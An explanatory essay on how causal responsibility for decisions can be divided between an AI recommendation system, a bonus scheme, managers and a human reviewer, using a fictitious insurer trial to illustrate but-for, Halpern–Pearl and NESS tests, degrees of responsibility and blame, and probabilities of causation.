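# Dividing causal responsibility between AI systems and human decision makers in organisations

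## The problem: two pressures toward one decision

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a person, system or organisation contributed to an outcome. It is distinct from blame and legal liability, although both usually depend on it. Dividing it is difficult when an organisation's AI system recommends a decision that would also benefit the people making it, because either the recommendation or the prospect of gain might have been enough to produce the decision. Philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and courts have worked on parts of this problem, largely in separate literatures.

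A hypothetical health insurer employs a reviewer to decide whether to pay claims. Two pressures may push the reviewer toward denial: an AI system that recommends it before the reviewer decides, and a bonus that rewards it. To measure the effect of each pressure, the insurer runs a trial with four groups of comparable claims. The reviewer decides one group under neither pressure, one with only the AI recommendation, one with only the bonus, and one with both. The insurer records the share of claims denied in each group.

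| | No bonus for denials | Bonus for denials |
|---|---|---|
| No AI recommendation | 10% | 60% |
| AI recommends denial | 70% | 80% |

The insurer, the trial and all four rates are fictitious.

Causation is usually established with the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. A reviewer may face both the recommendation and the bonus when either alone would have led them to deny a claim they would otherwise have paid. The test then implies that neither pressure caused the denial, because removing one would have left the other to produce it. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

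The trial makes overdetermination likely for many claims, but it doesn't prove it for any particular claim because a rate describes a group. Some of the denied claims had no merit, and the reviewer would have refused them anyway. Others may have been denied only because of the recommendation, and the table does not show which claims these were.

The but-for test does give a clear answer about one contributor, the reviewer. If the reviewer had approved the claim, the insurer would have paid it, so the reviewer's act counts as a cause of every denial, whatever led to it. An inquiry that stopped there would place all the responsibility on the person with the least say over the software and the pay scheme. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern using two terms from earlier literature. In a "liability sink", the nearest human bears the legal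 liability, and in a "moral crumple zone", that person takes the blame. The paper's real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had certainly been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about who was responsible for a denial may only be using "responsible" in different senses. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

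Causal responsibility is the most general kind. The AI system is causally responsible for a denial if its recommendation helped to cause it, and so is a bonus scheme that did the same, even though a bonus scheme is not an actor. Porter and colleagues require only that something be a cause, not that it be the only or most important one. They can therefore avoid the long philosophical dispute over what makes one cause weightier than another, but anyone who wants to divide causal responsibility has to return to it.

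Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties of a position. The reviewer's role is to read the medical record and apply the policy's terms. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The bonus violates the last condition because it pays the reviewer to reach one answer, while the role calls for an impartial reading. If the insurer also allows only a few minutes for a long file, the role may not be achievable either.

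Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, whether punishment or the payment of compensation. If the insurer refused a valid claim, a court might order it to compensate the policyholder. Under the common law of negligence, the policyholder would have to show that the insurer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that this kind of harm fell within the scope of the duty.

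The remaining sense, moral responsibility, has two levels in their account. It is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when they voluntarily caused something they could have foreseen. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. A manager who introduces the bonus knowing it will lead reviewers to refuse valid claims is responsible at both levels.

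In this scheme, causal responsibility is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated if investigators distinguish causal responsibility from the legal and moral kinds. Because both of those kinds require causal responsibility, a mistake about causation can also lead to mistakes about them. If a faulty test finds that neither the recommendation nor the bonus was a cause, investigators will exclude the vendor and the manager before anyone has asked about their duties.

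### The parties and their excuses

Four parties are involved when a claim is denied. The vendor supplies the AI system, which it may have developed itself or built on another company's general-purpose model. The deployer, here the insurer, uses the system to make decisions. It chooses when the recommendation appears on the screen and how much effort the reviewer needs to override it. The manager sets the targets and the bonus. The reviewer decides the claim. Real supply chains are often longer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties.

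Each of the four can claim that someone else is responsible, and companies have done so in real disputes. Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) recounts that SafeRent, which supplies software for screening tenants, argued that it only made recommendations and should not be held responsible for the final decision. Air Canada, a deployer, denied liability when its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information. In the insurer's case, the vendor could make the same argument as SafeRent, the manager could say that a target is not an instruction to refuse valid claims, and the reviewer could say that the system had recommended denial. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, describes how users shift their own responsibility to the machine by relying on it too much, while developers and deployers use it to evade their obligations.

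Some of these excuses are partly fair. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a risk can arise from the way several parties' contributions interact, without any single party's decision producing it, and may not appear until the system is in use. The insurer's vendor, for example, may never have heard of the bonus. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while keeping the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. These criteria are sensible, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would measure each party's contribution.

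### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

Some philosophers go further and conclude that no one is responsible for what certain machines do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected that.

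Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Programmers can inspect and correct explicit rules, but nobody can directly interpret the numerical weights in which a neural network stores what it has learned, so its makers can only try test cases and observe the output. Designers must also let a system that goes on learning in use make mistakes, because it needs them to improve. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent. People cannot supervise a machine effectively if it works too fast for them or has better information than they do. Yet Matthias thinks society will not give such machines up, and therefore faces a responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control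 to be justly held responsible.

In a footnote to that paper, Matthias considers having a human expert verify and take responsibility for each diagnosis made by a program that detects lung cancer. He sets this aside because the program was meant for places with no such expert, and adds that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. The insurer, however, kept its expert when it bought the machine. On the face of it there is no gap, since the reviewer had the file, could have rejected the recommendation, and made the decision.

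It is less certain whether that control is real. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information, even when the advice is wrong. A reviewer affected by it does little more than sign the decision, so Matthias's worry applies again. The bonus supports the opposite conclusion, because a reviewer who accepts bad advice for the money has exercised control, though badly, but the claim file looks the same in both cases.

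In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Goetze restates the gap for institutional decisions such as loans and adds a complication. In a large organisation, several people may each have some control and knowledge, but their contributions are too diffuse to say who should bear responsibility and to what extent. This is strictly a separate difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter which argues that AI need not create a responsibility gap, illustrates it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had faults. Several people were responsible for the disaster, but investigators could not easily establish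 who was responsible for what, and how far. The insurer's case is also a problem of many hands.

The fullest reply to Matthias is Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), which argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, meaning that others may ask a person to explain and justify what happened. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck is not to blame, but the parents may demand an account, and the driver would wrong them by dismissing the death as nothing to do with him. Many people who build, test, approve and use an AI system have obligations of this kind, so the vendor's engineers, the insurer, the manager and the reviewer may all owe the claimant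 an answer.

Most philosophers do not accept answerability without fault as genuine moral responsibility, and Kiener defends it by inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. On Kiener's account, someone must also have caused a harm to be answerable for it, so an overdetermined denial again raises the question of whether the vendor and the manager caused it. Goetze avoids this condition by basing the duty on a relationship. Goetze argues that those who create or deploy a system are connected to it through their professional roles, somewhat as parents are to their children, and should therefore explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and replace it if nobody can explain it. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* is more directly relevant to the bonus. Where no one seems responsible, it recommends looking to people who had control earlier and expected to benefit personally. In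 the insurer's case, that description could fit the manager as well as the reviewer.

These replies are persuasive on the point that matters most to a claimant, that somebody has to answer for the denial. But they do not establish how to divide causal responsibility for it, since four people can each owe a full explanation for a denial even if they contributed to it very unequally.

### Why the AI is a cause and not a defendant

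None of the replies makes the software answerable, and neither does current law. Only a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties, can be liable. Companies are legal persons, but Porter and colleagues point out that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they have no legal duties to breach.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm from AI that does not bind courts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the reasoning: an AI system cannot be liable, and because vicarious liability means being liable for another legal person's wrong, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one negligently. The insurer would therefore be liable for the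 reviewer's careless reliance on the recommendation, but not vicariously liable for the recommendation itself.

California reached a similar position by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A vendor could therefore try to show that the bonus produced the denial, but could not defend itself by arguing that its software had acted on its own.

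Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have gone further and enacted laws declaring that AI cannot be a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws as premature and too categorical. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee and identifies human accountability for harms as one of the legislators' main motives. With or without such a law, a court treats the AI's part in a denial as a fact about how the harm arose, and must then decide which people or companies should answer for it.

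### What each kind of evidence is for

Establishing such a fact takes more than one method, because knowing how often the bonus changes decisions is not enough to tell whether it changed a particular one. For a particular decision, an analyst can use formal counterfactual methods, which involve writing down how the recommendation, the bonus and the decision depend on one another, then working out what would have happened if the recommendation or the bonus had been different. Related methods divide an effect across many decisions. The reliability of the results depends on the accuracy of the model used.

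Controlled experiments provide the evidence needed for such a model. Researchers can vary the advice and the incentive separately, as in the insurer's trial, to measure the average effect of each and test whether people follow a machine out of habit or because it suits them. But laboratory volunteers may behave differently from reviewers with a caseload, so studies of deployed systems also matter. These show how staff behave at work with real claimants and targets, though an organisation rarely removes one pressure while keeping everything else the same.

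The audit log, a time-stamped record of what the system produced and what its users saw and did, is often the most direct evidence about an individual denial. It can show that the reviewer never opened the medical file, but not whether they skipped it because they trusted the software or because they were thinking of the bonus.

Studies of how people assign blame measure the judgements of observers, including mock jurors. They help predict how the public or a jury would react to the insurer, but observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about what caused the denial. Court decisions show who has to pay and under what rule. Judges have their own ways of dealing with several causes of one harm, and they also ask whether the reviewer was acting on the insurer's behalf. If so, the insurer may owe the claimant the full sum, however small its causal share.

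## Counterfactual tests for a single decision

The insurer's trial measures rates across groups of claims, but a policyholder wants to know why the insurer denied one claim. Suppose the AI system recommended denying a valid claim while the bonus was in force, and the reviewer denied the claim. A structural causal model can represent this case as a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a definition of causation on these models in 2001, and Halpern has since revised it.

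### Building the model

A model of the denied claim needs four variables, each with the value 0 or 1:

- A is 1 if the AI system recommends denial.
- B is 1 if the reviewer earns a bonus for denials.
- R is 1 if the reviewer decides to deny the claim.
- O, the outcome, is 1 if the insurer refuses to pay.

In this case all four variables equal 1. The insurer does whatever the reviewer decides, so O = R. The equation for R is harder to write because it describes how the reviewer responds to two pressures. If either pressure alone would have led the reviewer to deny the claim, R = max(A, B), which is 1 when at least one of A and B is 1. If it would have taken both, R = min(A, B).

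These equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. If a banking fault blocked the payment, O would be 1 whatever the reviewer had decided, and R would not change to match it. To find what would have happened without the recommendation, an analyst performs an intervention, which means setting A to 0, leaving the other equations unchanged and solving them again. With R = max(A, B) and the bonus still in force, R stays at 1 and so does O.

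The claim's merits, the reviewer's habits and the day's caseload are background variables, whose values the model takes as given. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls these variables exogenous and the rest endogenous, and only endogenous variables can count as causes. In Halpern's example, a model without a variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. Likewise, an analyst who treats the bonus as a background variable rules it out as a cause before the analysis begins.

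The equations are deterministic, although reviewers plainly differ. Halpern handles this by letting a background variable determine which equation applies on a given occasion. On that reading, the trial's 80% denial rate under both pressures means that the equations led to denial for 80 claims in every 100, not that each claim had an 80% chance of denial. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead builds chance into a model of several interacting decision makers.

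### Three tests of causation

In the but-for test, the analyst changes one variable and checks whether the outcome changes. The Halpern–Pearl definition lets the analyst change other variables first. Its 2005 version sets three conditions for an event to be a cause of an outcome. First, the event and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the event under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables. Third, the event must contain no superfluous parts. Without this condition, "the system recommended denial and the reviewer wore glasses" would count as a cause even if the glasses were irrelevant.

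When either pressure suffices, the contingency for testing the recommendation is that there was no bonus. In symbols, [A←0, B←0] gives O = 0 and [A←1, B←0] gives O = 1, where the brackets list the interventions. The definition accepts a contingency only if the outcome still occurs whenever the supposed cause keeps its actual value, even if the analyst applies only part of the contingency or restores other variables to their actual values. This excludes events that would have produced the outcome but never took effect.

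Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter and simpler version. The analyst may hold other variables at their actual values, but may not give them new ones. Since the bonus was in force, the analyst can no longer test the recommendation by assuming there was no bonus.

Lawyers have an alternative, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Tony Honoré and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, presents this as an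 account of natural causation and treats legal responsibility and liability as separate questions. The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition usually agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl one, and all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet them.

The table shows what each test identifies as a cause of the denial under four different accounts of how it came about.

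| How the denial came about | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl definition | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pressure suffices | Neither pressure | Each pressure (2005); the two together (2015) | Each pressure |
| The denial requires both | Each pressure | Each pressure | Each pressure |
| The recommendation pre-empts the bonus | Neither pressure | The recommendation | The recommendation, on a careful reading of "sufficient" |
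| A manager sets both, and either suffices | The manager's decision | The manager's decision, and the pressures as in the first row | The manager's decision and each pressure |

### When either pressure suffices, and when both are necessary

If either the recommendation or the bonus would have been enough on its own to produce the denial, neither passes the but-for test. Both are still causes under the 2005 definition, because the denial depends on the recommendation when there is no bonus, and on the bonus when there is no recommendation. The NESS test gives the same result more directly. The recommendation and the background conditions were together sufficient for the denial, but the background conditions alone were not. The same is true of the bonus.

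Under the 2015 version, the recommendation and the bonus together are the cause, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this version. The stricter wording also distinguishes this case from one in which the denial required both pressures, while the older definition treats the two cases identically.

A reviewer might need both pressures to refuse a valid claim if they distrust the software and would be ashamed to refuse one purely for money. The recommendation gives this reviewer an excuse, and the bonus gives them a reason to use it. Here R = min(A, B), so removing either pressure prevents the refusal. All three tests therefore count each pressure as a cause, and an investigator needs only the but-for test.

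### When one pressure gets there first

In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

The reviewer's decision could have the same form. Suppose the reviewer saw the recommendation and accepted it at once. Without the recommendation, they would have read on, thought about the bonus and denied the claim to earn it. The model needs two more variables. F is 1 if the reviewer follows the recommendation, and G is 1 if the reviewer acts for gain. F equals A, G is 1 only if B is 1 and F is 0, and R = max(F, G). In the actual case, F was 1 and G was 0.

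Without the recommendation, G would have been 1 and the reviewer would still have denied the claim. The but-for test therefore does not count the recommendation as a cause, just as it does not count the bonus. The 2015 definition lets the analyst hold G at its actual value of 0. The denial then depends on the recommendation, so the recommendation is a cause. The denial does not depend on the bonus, whichever variables the analyst holds at their actual values.

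The NESS test has more trouble here, because it is unclear what "sufficient" means. Halpern discusses Wright's case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, so the poisoning seems to pass the test. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without this condition, since Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's analysis as the most successful and influential of its time, but they too question its notions of necessity and sufficiency.

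Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, repairs the test by applying it link by link. The bonus could have caused the denial only by making the reviewer act for gain, and the reviewer never did, so the bonus is not a cause. Beckers then finds a flaw in the repaired test. If there had been no recommendation and the reviewer had denied the claim to get the bonus, the test would count the absence of a recommendation as a cause, because it allowed the bonus to influence the reviewer. Beckers's "counterfactual NESS" definition avoids this result by requiring that some alternative would not have led to the outcome along the same path or any part of it.

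An analyst who claims pre-emption needs evidence of the causal path that led to the decision. Halpern compares this to a shooting with two gunmen, where the side the bullet entered shows whose shot killed the victim. Evidence about a reviewer is much weaker, because F and G describe what went on in the reviewer's mind.

### When a manager sets both

Suppose one manager, in a single cost-cutting decision, set the system to recommend denial for this type of claim and introduced the bonus. Let M be 1 if the manager made that decision and 0 otherwise. Then A = M, B = M and R = max(A, B). If M had been 0, there would have been no recommendation and no bonus, and the reviewer would have paid the claim. The manager's decision therefore passes the but-for test, even though neither the recommendation nor the bonus does.

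The other tests give the same result. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The NESS test also counts the manager as a cause, through the chain from decision to recommendation to denial.

Halpern uses a model of this form to criticise a definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock that examines one causal path at a time. The manager's decision makes no difference through the recommendation if the analyst holds the bonus fixed, and none through the bonus if the analyst holds the recommendation fixed. An insurer could make the same mistake by asking one team to audit the software and another to audit the pay scheme. Each team would take the other pressure as given and conclude that the manager had changed nothing.

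The manager's decision would fail the but-for test if the vendor's default settings would have recommended denial anyway, because A would have stayed at 1. If two managers had divided the work, with one choosing the settings and the other designing the bonus, each manager's decision would also fail, because neither could have prevented the denial alone. An organisation that relied on the but-for test could therefore clear its managers of responsibility by splitting decisions between departments, which is a good reason to use one of the other tests.

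### Degree of responsibility

All three tests give a yes or no answer, but people usually want to know how much each party contributed. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure called the degree of responsibility, which equals 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

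Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each of the eleven voters has a degree of 1/6.

When either the recommendation or the bonus would have been enough pressure to produce the denial, removing the bonus makes the denial depend on the recommendation. Because this takes one change, the recommendation has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does the bonus. When the denial required both pressures, each has a degree of 1. The reviewer's decision has a degree of 1 in every version of the case, and so does the decision of a manager who set both pressures.

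These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total. The degrees of the eleven voters, at 1/6 each, add up to 11/6, and those of the six voters, at 1 each, add up to 6. In the case where the manager set both pressures and either sufficed, the degrees of the manager, the reviewer, the recommendation and the bonus add up to 3. A court therefore could not use a recommendation's degree of 1/2 as grounds for ordering the vendor to pay half the damages. Du and Chen (2026) use the measure in *Audita* to investigate failures in groups of AI agents, and state that the degrees need not sum to one. Numerical shares require a different kind of rule, such as the Shapley value.

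In the pre-emption case, the bonus has a degree of 0, but the degree of the recommendation depends on which contingencies the analyst accepts. If G is held at 0, removing the recommendation is enough to prevent the denial, so the recommendation has a degree of 1. However, this contingency describes a reviewer who wants the bonus, has no recommendation to follow and still does not act for gain, which contradicts the story. If the analyst rejects it as unreasonable, the bonus must also be removed, and the recommendation's degree falls to 1/2.

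Halpern admits that the measure is naive. It counts changes without weighing them, so a very small bonus and a recommendation that most reviewers obey each score 1/2 if either would have been enough. Halpern discusses alternatives, including weighting the variables and making the degree fall faster as N rises, but does not settle on one. The measure is also awkward for organisations, because if the insurer added a third sufficient pressure, such as a strict target for denials, the degree of each pressure would fall to 1/3 although the claimant would be no better off.

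### What each party knew

The degree of responsibility does not account for what a party knew when it acted, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that the party should have expected its action to have. To calculate it, the analyst lists the situations that the party considered possible before acting, multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation by that situation's probability, and adds up the results.

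In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The probabilities can reflect what a party believed or what it should have believed. If a doctor did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer may argue that the danger was well documented, and the degree is high based on what the doctor should have believed.

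Suppose the insurer's manager introduced the bonus when the AI system was already in use, and considered three possibilities equally likely. Reviewers might ignore the bonus (degree of responsibility 0), either the bonus or the AI system might be enough on its own to cause a denial (1/2), or a denial might require both (1). The manager's degree of blame is the average of these, (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2.

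Ignorance can lower or raise a party's degree of blame. A vendor that wrongly expected reviewers to check every recommendation would have a degree of blame near 0, unless it should have known about automation bias. But a vendor that expected reviewers to follow its system, and had never heard of the bonus, would have a degree of 1, because it thought its recommendation would be the only pressure. If it had known that the bonus would also be sufficient, its degree would have been 1/2. It is hard to see why learning about the bonus should halve the vendor's blame. The measure does not capture everything people mean by blame, and Chockler and Halpern do not claim that it does. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a party, although they think moral judgements need both.

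Beckers's definition of responsibility is meant to apply to AI systems as well as people. A party is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers treats anything an AI system does while its program runs correctly as under the system's control. A party meets the belief condition if it thought another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the party less likely to have caused it.

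That last provision covers two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire. Neither made the death more likely, so neither would be responsible under a rule based only on the probability of death. A vendor that knew about the bonus could likewise argue that the reviewer would have refused the claim anyway. This excuse fails under Beckers's definition because the vendor could have avoided causing a denial by withholding the recommendation, which would not have made a denial any more likely.

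Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, separate from Chockler and Halpern's. It measures how much the party believed its action raised the probability of the outcome, plus a weighted amount for how much the action raised the probability of causing it. A vendor that knew the trial's results and knew about the bonus would score 0.2 on the probability of a denial (80% minus 60%). A manager who added the bonus to the existing system would score 0.1 (80% minus 70%). Both scores leave out the weighted amount, because Beckers doesn't specify the weight.

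The definition is easier to apply to the vendor and the manager than to the software. A system that only estimates whether a claim meets the policy's terms does not estimate what the reviewer will do with its advice, so it has no belief about the probability of a denial to test against the condition.

### Choosing the model

The verdicts in the table depend on the model, and an analyst has some freedom in choosing one. When either pressure suffices, R = max(A, B). An analyst could add a variable that is 1 only when there is a bonus and no recommendation, and make R the maximum of A and this new variable. The new model predicts the same decision for every combination of recommendation and bonus, but the recommendation is now the only cause, and the bonus is not even part of a cause. Halpern demonstrates this with a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist. Similarly, an expert working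 for the vendor could add a variable that is 1 only when there is a recommendation and no bonus, which would make the bonus the only cause.

The result also depends on which values each variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the older versions of the definition, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, but not if its only choices were 0 and 100. Similarly, whether the bonus counts as a cause could depend on whether the analyst records the AI's advice as a yes/no answer or as a confidence score.

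Halpern accepts that the choice of model is partly subjective and regards this as a strength. The definition moves the dispute "to the right arena", which is the question of which model better represents the world. Lawyers already argue about this, and writing the model down at least shows exactly where they disagree. Different purposes can also justify different models. After a drunk teenager dies in a car crash, a road engineer may reasonably examine the bend in the road while a politician examines the drinking age.

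The worry that someone could obtain any verdict by adding enough variables is partly justified. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that the answer to whether one event caused another can switch between yes and no indefinitely as we add variables, even if every addition preserves the relations already in the model. Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and consider only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. With suitable assumptions about normality, a new variable can change a yes to a no, but later additions cannot change it back.

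Normality is also difficult to apply because, as Halpern says, what counts as normal can depend on how often something happens, on moral rules or on convention. If most insurers paid bonuses for denials, an analyst who went by frequency could call a world without them abnormal, and the bonus might no longer count as a cause. An analyst who went by the reviewer's duty to read the file impartially would reach the opposite conclusion. Halpern concedes that normality gives modellers more freedom and so makes any particular model harder to defend. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock also stress that modellers must justify their choices, and call for principles that distinguish reasonable from unreasonable models.

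Halpern's reply is convincing up to a point, because it is better to argue about whether the reviewer ever thought about the bonus than about the word "cause". But Halpern also says that people agree on the appropriate model in most examples. That may be true of examples about rocks and bottles, but the vendor, the manager and the reviewer have strong reasons to disagree about what motivated the reviewer.

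### Where the equations come from

A counterfactual test relies on equations that it cannot supply, and the insurer's trial only narrows them down. The calculation here assumes that neither pressure ever leads a reviewer to pay a claim they would otherwise have denied. Out of every 100 claims, reviewers deny 10 under neither pressure. The bonus alone adds 50 denials, the recommendation alone adds 60, and the two together add 70. If either pressure alone would produce e of those 70 denials, and m of them require both, then adding 50 and 60 counts the e claims twice and omits the m claims, so 110 − e + m = 70, or e = 40 + m. Since e cannot exceed the 50 denials that the bonus alone adds, it lies between 40 and 50, and m lies between 0 and 10.

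In at least half of the 80 denials made under both pressures, then, either pressure alone would have been enough. A larger trial of the same design still could not show whether both pressures operated in a given denial or one pre-empted the other, because both models predict the same decision in all four groups.

The method works best where engineers have written the rules down. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a tool in IBM's system for checking hardware designs. When a design fails a check, the tool marks the signals that caused the failure with red dots on a timing diagram. The engineers specified the property the design had to satisfy, so nobody has to guess the equations.

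Du and Chen extend this to groups of AI agents by rerunning them. Their system, Audita, keeps a signed record of every message between the agents. After a failure, it removes a suspect message, reruns the sequence and reports the message as a cause only if the risk of the failure drops. In simulated accidents where either of two commands was sufficient, it gave each command a degree of 1/2. In 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, it identified none, whereas language models acting as judges named one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". In another test, several language models solved school mathematics problems together. Between 95% and 98% of the failures were caused jointly by a model that made an error and another that was supposed to combine the answers correctly.

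The analysis gives exact results only if the investigator can rerun the software identically, and it assumes that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages. The insurer might meet both requirements for its AI system. But the reviewer will remember the claim, so the insurer cannot rerun the reviewer's decision identically, and the bonus can influence the reviewer without any recorded message.

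## Dividing responsibility across many decisions

An insurer or regulator looking at thousands of denials may only want to know how many to attribute to the AI recommendation and how many to the bonus, rather than the cause of each one. Under both pressures, the insurer's reviewers deny 80 of every 100 claims. Without the recommendation they deny 60, so removing it prevents 20 denials. Without the bonus they deny 70, so removing it prevents 10. With neither they deny only 10, so removing both prevents 70 denials, more than the 30 obtained by adding the two separate effects.

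Two separate audits, one of the software and one of the pay scheme, would explain 30 of the 70 extra denials. They would miss the other 40 because, when the insurer removes the recommendation, the bonus still produces most of the denials that the recommendation would have produced, and vice versa.

### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an outcome that happened would not have happened without a given cause. It applies the but-for test to a case when an investigator knows only which group the case came from. In *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out what trials and records can establish about PN.

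No trial can measure PN directly, because nobody can observe the same claim both with and without the recommendation. Two assumptions make it possible to calculate. Under exogeneity, the claims that received the recommendation are comparable with those that did not, as they are in the insurer's trial. Under monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention", the cause never stops the outcome from happening. Here that means that neither pressure ever leads a reviewer to pay a claim they would otherwise have denied. If P(y|x) is the rate of the outcome with the cause and P(y|x′) the rate without it, then

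PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x).

For a claim denied under both pressures, the PN of the recommendation is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. The PN of the bonus is (80 − 70)/80, or 12.5%, and the PN of the two together is (80 − 10)/80, or 87.5%. A policyholder who knows nothing else about the denial can say that the two pressures together very probably made the difference, but cannot say this of either pressure on its own.

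The vendor's figure depends heavily on how the insurer pays its staff. Without the bonus, the same recommendation would have a PN of (70 − 10)/70, or 86%. The bonus cuts this to 25%, although the software has not changed and more policyholders lose their claims.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as common with the cause as without it. With no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%. The relative risk is 1.33 for the recommendation (80/60), 1.14 for the bonus (80/70) and 8 for the two together (80/10), so a claimant who sued only the vendor or only the manager would not meet the threshold.

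The no-prevention assumption may be false, because some reviewers might distrust the software and read a file more carefully when it recommends denial. Tian and Pearl show that without the assumption a trial gives only a range. Here, the share of denials to which each factor made the difference is 25% to 50% for the recommendation, 12.5% to 37.5% for the bonus and 87.5% to 100% for the two together. The upper limits come from counting the claims that reviewers paid. With the bonus alone they paid 40 of every 100, so the recommendation could have made the difference to at most 40 of the 80 denials.

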